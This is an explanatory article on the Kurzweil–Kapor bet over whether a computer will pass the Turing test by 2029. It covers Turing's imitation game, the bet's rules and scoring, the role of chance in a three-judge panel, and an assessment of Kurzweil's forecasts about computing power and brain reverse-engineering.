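# The Kurzweil–Kapor Bet on the Turing Test: Its Terms, the Evidence So Far, and What Passing Would Show

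## The bet and the game it rests on

The Kurzweil–Kapor bet is a public wager on whether a computer will pass the Turing test before the end of 2029. The Turing test is a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with people and with a machine and tries to tell which is which. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, bet in 2002 that a machine would pass by the deadline. Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet that none would. The $20,000 stake goes to charity whoever wins.

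Both men knew computers from the business side. Kurzweil had founded companies in pattern recognition, music synthesis and speech recognition, according to TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil's 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today*. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002), published in *Wired*, introduced Kapor as an angel investor.

The bet's public page, *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), states the claim in the negative: "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." Kapor is therefore the predictor and Kurzweil the challenger, although *Wired* printed the claim the other way round, with Kurzweil on the side of "yes". "By 2029" could mean before that year begins or before it ends, but the rules, which Kurzweil published on his website in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), give him until the end of 2029.

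Kapor wrote in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that the test comes down to whether a computer can successfully impersonate a human. He thought that a machine with no body, senses or feelings could not do this in front of a smart judge who was determined to expose it. He also thought that nobody could foresee when, or even whether, a machine would manage it, and that the term of the bet was too short. Kurzweil expected computing hardware to match the brain's capacity well before 2029, and expected researchers to work out the brain's methods in time as well. He also claimed that only a machine with fully human-level intelligence could pass a properly designed test.

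Their bet was the first on Long Bets, a project run by the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking. Stewart Brand, founder of the early online community the Well, and Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, set up the project in 2002. They wanted to attach money and a permanent public record to forecasts that people usually make without staking anything and then forget.

In 2002, Long Bets required a bet to run for at least two years at even odds, concern a subject of social or scientific importance, and have an outright winner. Kelly (2008) explained in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* that the money goes to charities because of the laws against wagering. Long Bets invests the stakes during the bet and keeps half of the growth to cover its costs. The rest goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, if Kapor wins, or to the Kurzweil Foundation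 if Kurzweil wins. (Baer and colleagues gave the stake as $10,000, which is probably each man's half.) Bettors also have to publish their reasons, so both men's arguments are available in writing from the year of the bet.

This was the largest bet on the site for six years, until the investor Warren Buffett bet much more against a hedge fund operator. In the meantime, Kapor told Kelly that he would double, triple or quadruple the stake against Kurzweil or anyone else who expected such a machine by 2029.

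### Turing's game

Alan Turing was a British mathematician who helped break the German Enigma code during the Second World War and later worked on some of the first computers (Shieber, 2004). *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), published in the philosophy journal *Mind*, takes up the question "Can machines think?" Turing argued against answering it by defining "machine" and "think" according to common usage, because that would imply that an opinion poll could settle the matter, which he thought absurd. He instead proposed a closely related but less ambiguous question, which he stated in terms of a game.

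In its first version, Turing's game has three human players: a man, a woman and a judge, whom Turing calls the interrogator. The judge sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must finally say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly. If X is the man and the judge asks how long X's hair is, he may describe a woman's haircut of the day, with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the judge, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can say that she is the real woman and that the judge should ignore the other player, but this helps little, because the man can type the same thing.

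The players type because their voices would give them away. Turing's ideal arrangement was a teleprinter, a device that sends typed text from one room to another.

Turing then has a machine take the man's place and asks whether the judge will go wrong as often as in the game between the man and the woman. He replaced "Can machines think?" with this question and called the whole thing the imitation game, which later became known as the Turing test.

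Readers have long wondered why Turing's game begins with a man and a woman. Jack Copeland (2004), in his introduction to Turing's paper, doubts some commentators' conclusion that the machine must pretend to be a woman, as the man did. Later in the paper Turing has a man play against the machine, which makes little sense if the machine is supposed to pass for a woman, and in a 1952 discussion he said that the machine has to pretend to be a man. Copeland thinks the opening game is part of the scoring. It measures how often a judge goes wrong when a man imitates a woman, and the machine has to match that rate.

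Turing limited the conversation to text to hide the players' voices and to draw a sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities. He saw no point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh. The judge may raise almost any subject but may not demand a practical demonstration, so a player can boast of its strength or beauty as much as it likes. In Turing's sample questions, the judge asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the solution to a small chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The imagined player declines the sonnet, saying it never could write poetry. It takes about thirty seconds over the sum and answers 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but it suits the game, because a machine that added instantly and perfectly would give itself away.

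Turing saw that these terms might put the machine at an unfair disadvantage. A man who tried to pass for a computer would fail at once because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Turing accepted that this was a strong objection, but replied that we need not worry about it if a machine can play the game well anyway.

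### What Turing left open

Turing left out many details needed to run the game. When Kurzweil introduced the rules of the bet, he remarked that Turing was "very specifically nonspecific", and gave as examples the length of the questioning and the sophistication of the judge and the human foils (the real people whom the judge questions alongside the machine). Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, add that Turing did not say how much the players should know about one another in advance or what incentives they should have.

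Many experimenters allow five minutes of questioning, a figure that comes from a forecast in Turing's paper, not from its description of the game. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Whether this prediction also sets a standard for the test is a matter of interpretation. His description of the game does not rule out a two-hour interview by a specialist.

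The pass mark is the least settled of all. Suppose judges are wrong in 30 of 100 games between a man and a woman, and again in 30 of 100 games after a machine takes the man's place. By the question Turing actually asked, the machine has done as well as the man. It has also just reached the level in his forecast, at which judges are right 70 per cent of the time. But because the judges still picked correctly in 70 games, a stricter experimenter would say that the machine failed, and would require that judges do no better than chance.

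These gaps matter for the bet because people who disagree about whether machines have already passed are often talking about different tests. One person may mean a few minutes of conversation with an ordinary member of the public, while another means a long cross-examination by someone who knows where machines go wrong. Kurzweil and Kapor addressed this by writing their own rules, with two-hour interviews and a committee to choose the judges.

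### Two-party and three-party tests

Experimenters have mostly used two designs. In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single hidden candidate, which may be a person or a machine, and says whether it is human. In a three-party test, the judge talks to one person and one machine and says which is human. Turing's own game is a three-party test.

The usual measure for the three-party test is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. If the judges pick the machine in 20 games out of 100, its win rate is 20%, and the judges were right in the other 80%.

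If judges guess, the machine's win rate is 50%. A judge who tosses a coin to choose between the two windows will pick the machine half the time. A judge who picks the left-hand window in every game does no better, provided that the experimenter seats the machine at random. Over 100 games, such judges would pick the machine about 50 times, though chance alone could easily make it 45 or 55. A win rate far below 50% therefore means that the judges can find the human. A rate far above 50% means that they can tell the two apart in some way but mistake the machine for the person.

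A two-party test has no such fixed point, because the machine's score depends on how trusting the judges are. A judge who calls every candidate human gives a perfect score to the machine, but also to every real person. A judge who calls every candidate a machine gives the same machine a score of zero. To interpret a two-party score, we need to know how often the same judges accepted real people as human. In the three-party test, each judge must call exactly one of the two candidates human, so a general leaning towards trust or suspicion cancels out.

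Jones and Bergen give this as one reason for thinking the three-party test is harder for a machine. Their other reason is that the judge can compare the machine directly with a real person, instead of with a mental picture of how people behave. They conclude that people might easily mistake a machine that does well in a two-party test for a human, but that a machine that reaches 50% in a three-party test is indistinguishable from one. However, bored or careless judges will also produce a score of 50%, whatever the machine is like. Such a score is therefore little evidence about a strong program unless the researcher shows that the same judges can catch a weak one.

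The bet uses elements of both designs. Each judge interviews one computer and three human foils, labels each as human or machine, then ranks all four by how human they seemed.

Researchers now run such tests mostly on large language models. Developers train these programs on very large amounts of text to continue it, and then usually train them further to follow instructions. During a test, the model receives written instructions and the conversation so far, and produces the next message.

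### Ability, outcome and meaning

People arguing about the bet tend to confuse three questions. The first is whether a machine is able to pass, which has no answer until somebody specifies the test. Turing meant the question very generally. He expected readers to ask why nobody simply tried the experiment on the computers of 1950, and replied that he was asking whether there are imaginable computers that would do well. Kurzweil and Kapor's bet is narrower. It is about whether a machine can withstand two hours at a time of questioning by judges whom a committee has picked.

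Kurzweil wins the bet only if somebody convenes a session under the agreed rules and the computer passes in it before the end of 2029. Otherwise Kapor wins, however capable machines are by then. Luck could also favor Kurzweil, because a panel has only three judges, and a machine that most people would recognize as a machine might happen to fool all three.

Kurzweil and Kapor also disagreed about what a pass would show. Kurzweil held that no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence could get a machine through a well-designed test, so he saw a pass as strong evidence of human-level intelligence. Kapor based his case on the difficulty of impersonation, and regarded the test as a provocative thought experiment that AI enthusiasts had turned into a goal. The bet cannot settle this disagreement, because the judges' vote would show only that they took the machine for a person. Someone could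 consistently believe that a machine is able to pass, that the money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation because nobody will stage the session properly, and that a pass would show only skill at imitation.

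## The rules of the bet and how a result is reached

Kurzweil and Kapor discussed the rules of their bet for months before agreeing on them, as Kurzweil (2014) recalled in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*. Kurzweil prepared the text in consultation with Kapor, according to their public page. The test might take place decades later, so they fixed the main points and left the detailed procedure to a committee. Several important questions therefore have no answer yet.

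### Humans and computers

The bettors first had to define the two kinds of player. Kurzweil wrote that this was not straightforward, because they had to decide whether a judge could have any nonbiological thinking processes in the brain and whether the machine could have biological parts.

The rules define a Computer as any form of nonbiological intelligence, hardware and software together. It may use any technology, including artificial imitations of neurons, but it may not include a human being or biological neurons. A large language model qualifies, and so would a detailed simulation of a brain, but a chip with living nerve cells would not. A machine would also break the rule if a person secretly typed some of its answers. The definition does not prohibit searching the web during an interview or combining several models, although the committee could restrict this when it specifies the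 equipment.

The rules define a Human as a biological person, as the term was understood in 2001, whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machines, either internally, as with neural implants, or externally, as with "the use of an external computer". The rules also exclude anyone whose intelligence has been genetically enhanced beyond the human level of 2001. An implant that only restores a lost function, such as the cochlear implants Kurzweil mentions in his essay for the bet, would probably not count as an enhancement. The definition applies to the judges, the human foils and the committee members.

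The part about external computers has become awkward, because many people now look things up, write and work through problems with the help of a language model, and a literal reading could exclude all of them. The bettors can hardly have intended that reading, since it would also have excluded most office workers in 2002, and probably the bettors themselves. The judges also need a computer to hold the interviews.

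Under a more workable reading, judges and foils may not use machine help during the test. A foil could not paste in a chatbot's replies, and a judge could not run a candidate's answers through a program that detects machine-written text. This would make the bet a test of what unaided people can notice. A judge who has learned how language models tend to write from years of working with them would still be allowed, because that judge would be relying on their own knowledge. The committee would still have to confirm this reading and find a way to check that the foils comply.

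### The committee and the people it chooses

The committee has three members. Kurzweil or his designee takes one seat, Kapor or his designee takes another, and these two choose the third member. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation appoints someone it considers qualified to represent a "middle ground" position.

If either bettor is not available, the foundation also fills his seat and must do its best to find someone who represents the views in his 2002 essay. In 2029, a stand-in for Kapor might therefore have to argue his side from a text written long before large language models existed.

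The committee appoints three judges and three foils "using its best judgment". The judges should not know the foils personally or by reputation. Otherwise, a judge could recognize an acquaintance by a shared memory or turn of phrase, which would identify a human without testing the computer.

The rules set no qualifications for judges. Kurzweil's essay assumes a competent judge, and Kapor's assumes a smart one who is determined to expose the machine, but neither man made this a requirement. The three judges could be specialists in language models or people who have never thought about the subject. The rules also set no qualifications for the foils, who could be witty and talkative or terse.

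The committee also writes the instructions for the judges, foils and computer, specifies the equipment, and decides how to verify that nobody cheats. Its main task is to prevent cheating. Where the rules don't cover something, it should follow Turing's 1950 paper, but that paper leaves many of the same details open. Each bettor controls one seat, so the third member is likely to decide whenever the other two disagree. This assumes that the committee votes by majority, since the bettors left it to choose how to resolve deadlocks.

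### Sessions and the deadline

A computer takes the test in a formal session. Kurzweil or his designee, any other committee member, or the Long Now Foundation may call a session, and whoever calls it selects or provides the computer. This rule doesn't name Kapor, but he can call a session as a committee member.

If Kurzweil, his designee or a committee member calls a session before the final one, that person must provide or raise the money for it. The foundation may refuse to run more than two such sessions if it finds that more would be an excessive administrative burden.

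The final session should take place in 2029, but the rule that the caller pays does not apply to it, and the bettors did not say who would pay instead. The Long Now Foundation is the obvious candidate, because it uses its share of the growth of the stakes to pay for adjudicating bets. The rules also do not require anyone to call the final session, though they are written as if it were certain to happen.

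A failed session does not end the bet. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes in any session by the deadline. Otherwise Kapor wins, even if no session takes place.

The "By 2029" in the bet's title is ambiguous, but the rules set the deadline as "prior to the end of the year 2029". They also provide for a final session in 2029, which would make no sense under an earlier deadline. The judges therefore have to vote by December 31, 2029. A session called in mid-December might well come too late, because the committee first has to find the judges and foils and settle the procedure, and the three trials then involve at least 72 hours of interviews.

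The title is also ambiguous about which tests count. Taken alone, "no computer ... will have passed the Turing Test" could refer to any such test anywhere, but the rules count only a pass "as described above", meaning under their own procedure. The Manifold prediction market question *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* counts only a test that the Long Now Foundation arranges. This is slightly too narrow, because Kurzweil or a committee member may also call a session and pay for it, though the committee would still set the procedure.

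### The interviews

Each session consists of at least three trials. In every trial, each of the three judges interviews the computer and the three foils separately, for two hours each. Each judge therefore spends 8 hours on interviews per trial, and the panel spends 24, or 72 hours over three trials. Each foil is interviewed for 6 hours per trial.

The interviews take place by text, as in an "instant messaging" chat of 2001, with no voice or video. Kapor wrote in his essay that a judge may raise any subject and explore unusual links between art, science, personal history and social relationships. Kurzweil agreed that the judge may ask about anything, including current events and the candidate's subjective experiences.

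The foils have instructions to respond in as human a way as possible, and the computer has the same aim. None of the four candidates has to tell the truth, and any of them may invent a life story. The computer practically has to, because an honest answer about its childhood would reveal that it is a machine. *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (Kurzweil, 2002) argues that this puts the machine at a disadvantage, because even people find it harder to defend a fictional history than a real one. It concludes that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass for a human in a valid test.

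But the freedom to invent a personal history also helps the machine, because it can choose one that is easy to defend. A candidate who claims to be a child, or to speak little English, has an excuse for ignorance and odd phrasing. Kurzweil objected to this in 2014, when a chatbot posed as a 13-year-old who was not a native speaker of English, because he thought the pose effectively restricted the conversation. Yet the rules of his bet permit fictional histories and make no exception for such poses, so the committee would have to forbid them in its instructions if it agreed with him.

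The bettors also left open whether judges may compare notes before they vote. If they may not, the computer could claim to be a nurse from Ohio to one judge and a retired sailor to another, and no judge would notice. The bettors did not settle whether the same judges and foils serve in all three trials. If they do, a judge who remembers the foils from the first trial could identify the computer in the second by elimination. Using new people for every trial would avoid this, but the committee would then have to find nine judges and nine foils.

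### The two conditions for a pass

After the interviews, each judge labels each of the four candidates as human or machine. The computer passes the determination test, the first condition, if at least two of the three judges label it human.

Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). A candidate's median rank is the middle of its three ranks. The computer passes the second condition, the rank test, if its median equals or exceeds the medians of at least two of the three foils. The computer must pass both tests.

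Suppose that all three judges call the computer human and give these ranks:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Foil A | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Every judge decides the computer is human, so it passes the determination test. But its median rank is 1, lower than every foil's, so it fails the rank test and therefore the trial. This might happen if the judges found all four candidates believable but the computer the least believable.

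Now suppose that at least two judges call the computer human and that the ranks are as follows:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Foil B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil C | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The computer's median of 3 equals Foil A's and exceeds those of B and C. It passes both tests, although every judge found at least one foil more human. *A computer beating humans and passing Turing's test wasn't a fair fight*, an article in The Conversation, makes the rank test sound harder than it is. It says the computer must have "outdone" the human subjects in the overall ordering, but a tie with the middle foil is enough.

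The rank test matters because a computer could easily pass on the labels alone. The rules allow a judge to call all four candidates human, so a trusting panel could pass a weak machine, as in a two-party test. Ranking makes the judges compare the candidates, and a judge who suspects the computer at all will tend to rank it low, even without being sure enough to call it a machine.

The bettors did not specify how the committee should instruct the judges, and those instructions could change the determination test considerably. If judges who cannot tell the candidates apart may use the labels freely and toss a coin for each candidate, the computer passes half the time. If the committee tells them that exactly one candidate is a machine and asks them to name it, each guessing judge will call the computer human three times out of four, and the computer will pass 84% of the time.

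The rank test also makes the choice of foils important. In the second example, two judges put Foil C last, perhaps because C was tired or gave very short answers. Each foil who makes a poor impression lowers the standard the computer has to meet, so Kapor's representative on the committee has good reason to insist on lively foils.

### How much depends on chance

With only three judges, luck plays a large part. Let p be the probability that the computer fools any one judge into labeling it human, and suppose that the judges decide independently. The computer fools exactly two judges with probability 3p²(1−p), since any one of the three could be the judge it doesn't fool, and it fools all three with probability p³. Its probability of passing the determination test in one trial is therefore 3p²(1−p) + p³.

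At p = 0.3 this gives 0.216, so a computer that seven out of ten judges would recognize as a machine still has a better than one-in-five chance of passing the determination test. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), a post on a Harvard blog, attributes to Turing a stricter pass mark, under which judges must do no better than chance. The computer would fail by that standard. A larger panel would make a lucky pass very unlikely. If the computer had to fool two-thirds of 30 judges, it would pass less than once in a thousand attempts.

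The bettors required at least three trials in a session but did not specify how many the computer has to pass. Three trials could reduce or increase the effect of luck, depending on how the committee combines the results. The table gives the probability of passing the determination test under three possible policies, if the trials are also independent.

| Chance of fooling one judge | One trial | Any of three trials | At least two of three | All three |
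|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.48 |

For a machine with p = 0.3, the chance of success ranges from 1% to 52%, depending on the policy. The rank test would lower all these figures by an amount that depends on how often judges who call the machine human also rank it well.

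The wording of the rules fits the first policy best. The judges vote at the end of each trial, the two conditions apply to those votes, and a computer that meets both has passed "the Turing Test". On this reading, a single good trial would win Kurzweil the bet. But then it is hard to see why he and Kapor required three trials, since repetition would only give the computer more chances to be lucky. The rules also require "at least" three, so there could be more. With ten trials, a machine with p = 0.3 would pass the determination test at least once 91% of the time. Two early sessions and a final one, with three trials each, would likewise give it nine attempts and an 89% chance of at least one success.

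Requiring the computer to pass all three trials would be too strict, because even a human in its place would usually fail. If a fourth person secretly replaced the computer and the judges had no reason to prefer any of the four candidates, each judge would be equally likely to rank them in any order. That person would pass the rank test in 9 trials out of 16, or about 56%. (Without ties the chance would be exactly half, since the top two of the four would pass, but ties count in the computer's favor.) The person would pass the rank test in at least two of three trials 59% of the time, but in all three only 18% of the time.

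A majority of trials is therefore the most reasonable policy, though the text does not require it. Even under this policy, a machine that nobody could distinguish from a person would often fail by chance. The committee should choose the policy before the first session, because afterward each side will know which policy favors it.

All these figures assume that the verdicts are independent, which is doubtful. The three judges face the same machine, probably with the same persona prompt, and the others may well notice a weakness that one judge finds. If the judges always agreed, the chance of passing the determination test in one trial would be p, or 30% instead of 22% in the example. If the verdicts were also the same from one trial to the next, further trials would add no information. The real figures probably lie between those for independence and those for complete agreement. Controlled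 experiments can measure how often machines fool judges, but we can use such a measurement for p only if the conditions resemble those of the bet.

### Changing the rules and settling the result

Kurzweil and Kapor can change the general rules by agreement. If either of them is unavailable, the committee can do it. In both cases a change needs one of four grounds:

- The rules are inconsistent.
- They conflict with Turing's intention of determining human-level intelligence in a machine.
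- They are unfair.
- They are infeasible to implement.

The committee can fill gaps in the rules without any of these grounds, since supplying missing details is part of its job. It could decide how to combine the trials, or ban childlike personas, without changing any rule. Shortening the interviews from two hours to fifteen minutes would change a rule, and inconvenience alone would not justify it. The definition of a Human is perhaps the best candidate for an amendment because, taken literally, it might leave nobody eligible to serve.

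The second ground makes Kurzweil's view of the test part of the rules, though whether Turing intended the test to detect human-level intelligence is open to argument. The introduction to the rules also adopts this view, stating that a computer which judges cannot reliably unmask "is considered to have demonstrated human-level intelligence". Kapor's acceptance of this wording for the bet does not make it true. He also could not refuse to concede by arguing that a machine had passed by mere mimicry, because the two pass conditions concern only the judges' labels and ranks.

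Long Bets' general rules allow some flexibility in settling the bet. Every bet ends in a win or a loss, with no partial wins. If both bettors are alive at the end and agree on who won, their agreement settles the bet. Kapor could therefore concede without a session if he became convinced that a machine would pass, and the two men could accept the result of a session that departed slightly from their rules. If they disagree, or if either has died, the Long Now Foundation decides. It receives the same share of the growth whoever wins, so it has no financial reason to prefer either side.

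## Kurzweil's case that a machine will pass

Kurzweil gave his reasons in 2002, in an essay for the bet and a short reply to Kapor. His argument comes down to four premises:

1. Written language can express the whole range of human thought, so a judge can probe all of it by text.
2. The computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially, and silicon chips will match the brain's capacity before 2020.
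3. Researchers who scan and model the brain will learn its methods and be able to reproduce them in machines "well within thirty years".
4. A machine with these methods can then acquire human knowledge, largely by reading.

In his essay on Kapor and Kurzweil's public page, Kurzweil used the first premise mainly to argue that only a machine with human-level intelligence could pass. But his prediction requires the converse, that a machine with human-level intelligence could pass. If a less intelligent machine could also pass, his forecast would be easier to fulfill, and only his view of what a pass shows would be weakened. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the other three premises.

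### Computing power

Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per second per connection. This gives 2 × 10^16 operations per second, which he considered conservatively high. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he expected supercomputers to reach this level by 2010 and a $1,000 machine to reach it around 2023. He added that even an error of several orders of magnitude would shift such dates by relatively few years. If computing power doubles every year, an error by a factor of 1,000 would shift them by ten years, which is small on the scale of a century but more than a third of the bet's term.

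Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is the claim that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. Any one method of computing eventually reaches its limits, but a new one replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. In his simple mathematical model, V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is the stock of knowledge about building computers. If V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, then V grows exponentially, by a constant percentage each year. Kurzweil then added N, the total spending on computing, which also grows exponentially. If W grows at a rate proportional to N × V, the percentage growth of V is proportional to N, so it rises every year.

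He called this second pattern double exponential growth and thought the historical data showed it. By his figures, computing power per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

His later figures support exponential growth but not the acceleration. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024), he wrote that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months, the rate he gives in the book. Doubling every year would have produced a factor of about 260,000, and accelerating growth would have produced more. In a Science Friday interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he described his chart as an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means a constant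 rate of growth. In 2001 he had reported that his line curved upward.

The forecast for a $1,000 machine also looks too early. The latest figure Kurzweil gave in the interview was 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000. This is about 150 times less than the 2 × 10^16 he had expected around 2023, and at 16 months per doubling, closing the gap would take almost ten more years. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, he had lowered the brain estimate to 10^16 but kept the date, which halves the shortfall. The comparison is rough because the 2001 projection counted neural-network operations that he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. This difference could explain much of the gap.

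However, the bet doesn't require a cheap machine, and sufficiently powerful hardware arrived before its deadline. According to Kurzweil's 2024 book, a 2023 Google cloud machine could perform about 2.6 × 10^19 operations per second, 1,300 times his higher estimate for the brain.

### Copying the brain's methods

Kurzweil wrote that without the right methods, powerful hardware would give us only extremely fast calculators, and he considered finding those methods the harder problem. He proposed to find them by reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out how it operates and building machines on the same principles. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) summarizes his side of the bet as a prediction about reverse-engineering.

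He offered evidence that this work was well under way. Researchers had detailed mathematical models of several dozen of the brain's several hundred types of neurons, and had reverse-engineered about two dozen of its several hundred regions. Lloyd Watts had modeled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. His work also suggested that a machine could reproduce a region's function with about a thousandth of the computation that the region's neurons could theoretically perform. Kurzweil expected scanners the size of blood cells to travel through the brain's capillaries within 20 to 25 years, although he thought researchers might not need them, because the connections within a region follow regular patterns.

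He also argued that the brain's initial design must be fairly simple. He estimated that the genome, with repetition removed, contains 23 million bytes of useful information, far too little to list the brain's 100 trillion connections. The genome must instead specify processes by which the brain organizes itself as it encounters the world. Engineers would therefore have to copy those processes and then educate the machine, but not program every connection.

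This is a reasonable argument that the task is finite, but it doesn't establish how long the task will take. Going from two dozen regions to several hundred requires only about four doublings, but Kurzweil didn't say how long one doubling takes. The remaining regions could also be much harder to understand than those involved in hearing. Thirty years from 2002 is after the bet ends, so his estimate supports his side only if "well within" thirty years means early enough to meet the deadline.

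AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* finds the same problem in the 2005 version of his case. In it, he noted that the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year, and inferred that understanding would keep pace. AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, objects that he never measured this progress in years or compared it with hardware progress. It is therefore unclear why the methods should arrive on time, since doubling the data about the brain need not double our understanding of it.

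Large language models made most of this program unnecessary. Their developers did not scan a brain and copy its regions, yet such models passed the short tests that Jones and Bergen ran. Meanwhile, two of Kurzweil's forecasts about brain research have not come true. In 2001 he expected complete maps of the relevant features of every neuron and connection in the human brain by the 2020s, and an undated list of his forecasts in Computerwoche, a German computer magazine, includes computers simulating an entire brain by 2025.

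Kurzweil now describes deep learning, the method behind language models, as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the part of the brain he associates with abstract thought. This description makes the third premise look more successful than it was. Deep learning uses networks of simple connected units, an idea loosely inspired by neurons. But the same book traces this approach to AI pioneers whom Kurzweil met in 1964, so it can't have come from the brain scanning he forecast in 2002. A machine may also match some of the neocortex's abilities without using its methods.

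### Learning by reading

The fourth premise proved much more accurate. Kurzweil expected that once a machine had mastered basic language skills, it would rapidly read all human literature and millions of websites. In 2001 he predicted that machines would learn to read independently in the second decade of the century. He also stressed that machines can share what they learn. His team had spent years training a computer to recognize speech, but anyone could then download the result in seconds. Language models have the same advantage, since a developer can train a model once and then run many copies.

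But Kurzweil had the order wrong. In his account, engineers first copy the brain's methods, then the machine learns basic language, and finally it educates itself by reading. A language model instead learns language by reading, and acquires much of its knowledge at the same time.

Kapor had objected that people learn mainly from experience and never write most of it down. Kurzweil called this Kapor's most compelling argument and agreed that most experience is not book learning. He answered that machines with bodies would learn by dealing directly with people, and could also observe a huge amount of human interaction over the web. He imagined this as "full immersion", which is much richer than the written conversations in a language model's training text. In this reply, he therefore didn't explain how a machine trained on text could make up for the missing experience.

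### His answers to Kapor

Kapor objected that a computer has no body, senses or feelings. Kurzweil replied that machines would have bodies too, in both physical and virtual reality. He took the objection seriously, having written in 2001 that many or most of our goals concern our bodies and that a disembodied mind would quickly get depressed. He could have replied instead that a machine doesn't need a body to discuss having one. If a language model without a body passes the test, Kapor's objection will have been wrong, but not for the reason Kurzweil gave.

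Kurzweil agreed that emotion is at least as basic as cognition. He thought perceiving and responding to emotion was the most complex thing people do, which is why he wanted to make it the main target of reverse-engineering. He saw no reason we couldn't understand the biological system that produces our emotions. This answer depends on the third premise, so it has the same problems.

Kapor also suspected that Kurzweil was stretching a metaphor by treating the brain as a computer. Kurzweil replied that future machines would not resemble the computers of 2002. He expected them to imitate the brain, which performs an enormous number of slow operations at once and combines digital and analog methods. When Kapor pointed to the role of hormones, Kurzweil answered that the hormonal system is far simpler than the nervous system and carries little information. He thought Kapor was really arguing that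 humans contain some other kind of "stuff" that machines can't reproduce. Kurzweil maintained that the scale of the nervous system was enough to explain the subtlety of human behavior. Kapor had already called this an assumption rather than a result, and Kurzweil's reply didn't prove it.

Kurzweil's reply about consciousness was stronger because it required no forecast about neuroscience. He distinguished the ability to reflect on oneself, which shows in behavior, from subjective experience, which may not. The Turing test measures performance, so of the two, a machine needs only the first to pass.

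Kurzweil was also right about expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Kapor cited their failure in the 1980s as a warning, and Kurzweil answered that the core strength of human intelligence is recognizing patterns, not applying rules. His 2024 book explains that n rules have 2^n − 1 combinations, counting each rule on its own, and any of them might go wrong. Ten rules have 1,023 combinations and twenty have more than a million, so correcting one mistake easily creates others. The language models that do well in Turing tests learn patterns from examples, as he expected.

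Kurzweil ended his reply by asking whether Kapor appreciated the power of the technology to come. He wrote that the rate of fundamental innovation was doubling every decade, so the next thirty years would bring as much progress as 140 years at the 2002 rate. He apparently counted each decade at the rate reached by its end, which gives 20 + 40 + 80 years. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is about 100 years. This part of his case is almost impossible to check because it is hard to say what would count as a year of progress.

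### Reaching the forecast by another route

If a language model passes a session in 2029 and Kurzweil wins, we would still have to ask how far the result supports the reasoning in his essay.

Suppose an investor predicts that a drug company will double in value because its cancer drug will succeed. The cancer drug fails, but the same laboratory produces a successful heart drug, and the company doubles in value anyway. If she also believed when she made the prediction that the laboratory was well equipped and would find something, the outcome gives some support to that broader opinion, but not to her opinion of the cancer drug.

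Kurzweil did hold something like the broader opinion. In 2001 he named several routes to human-level intelligence, including training large neural networks, combined with other techniques, to understand language and absorb the knowledge in written documents, which is roughly what developers later did. But he called copying the brain the most compelling route and relied on it heavily in his essay for the bet. He deserves some credit for seeing the other possibility, but less than if he had based his case on it.

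A win would also support his second premise, because training language models takes an enormous amount of computation. Someone who expected computing to stay expensive would have had little reason to expect such models. But to get a date from the growth of computing power, we also need to know how much power a machine requires to pass, and Kurzweil took that threshold from the brain. There is no obvious reason why a different method should need the same amount, so if the date turns out to be right, that may be partly luck.

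In his recent account of his reasoning, Kurzweil gives computing power a larger role. He told Science Friday that he had used his chart for most of his predictions, and had figured that about a trillion calculations per second would match what people can do, which he expected in 2029. That figure is lower than his 2001 estimate for the brain, by a factor of 20 if he meant a trillion per dollar (10^15 for $1,000) and by a factor of 20,000 if he meant a trillion in total. He may have been simplifying for the radio. His essays of 2001 and 2002 are better evidence of how he reasoned at the time, and in them he gives more weight to the brain's methods than to its speed.

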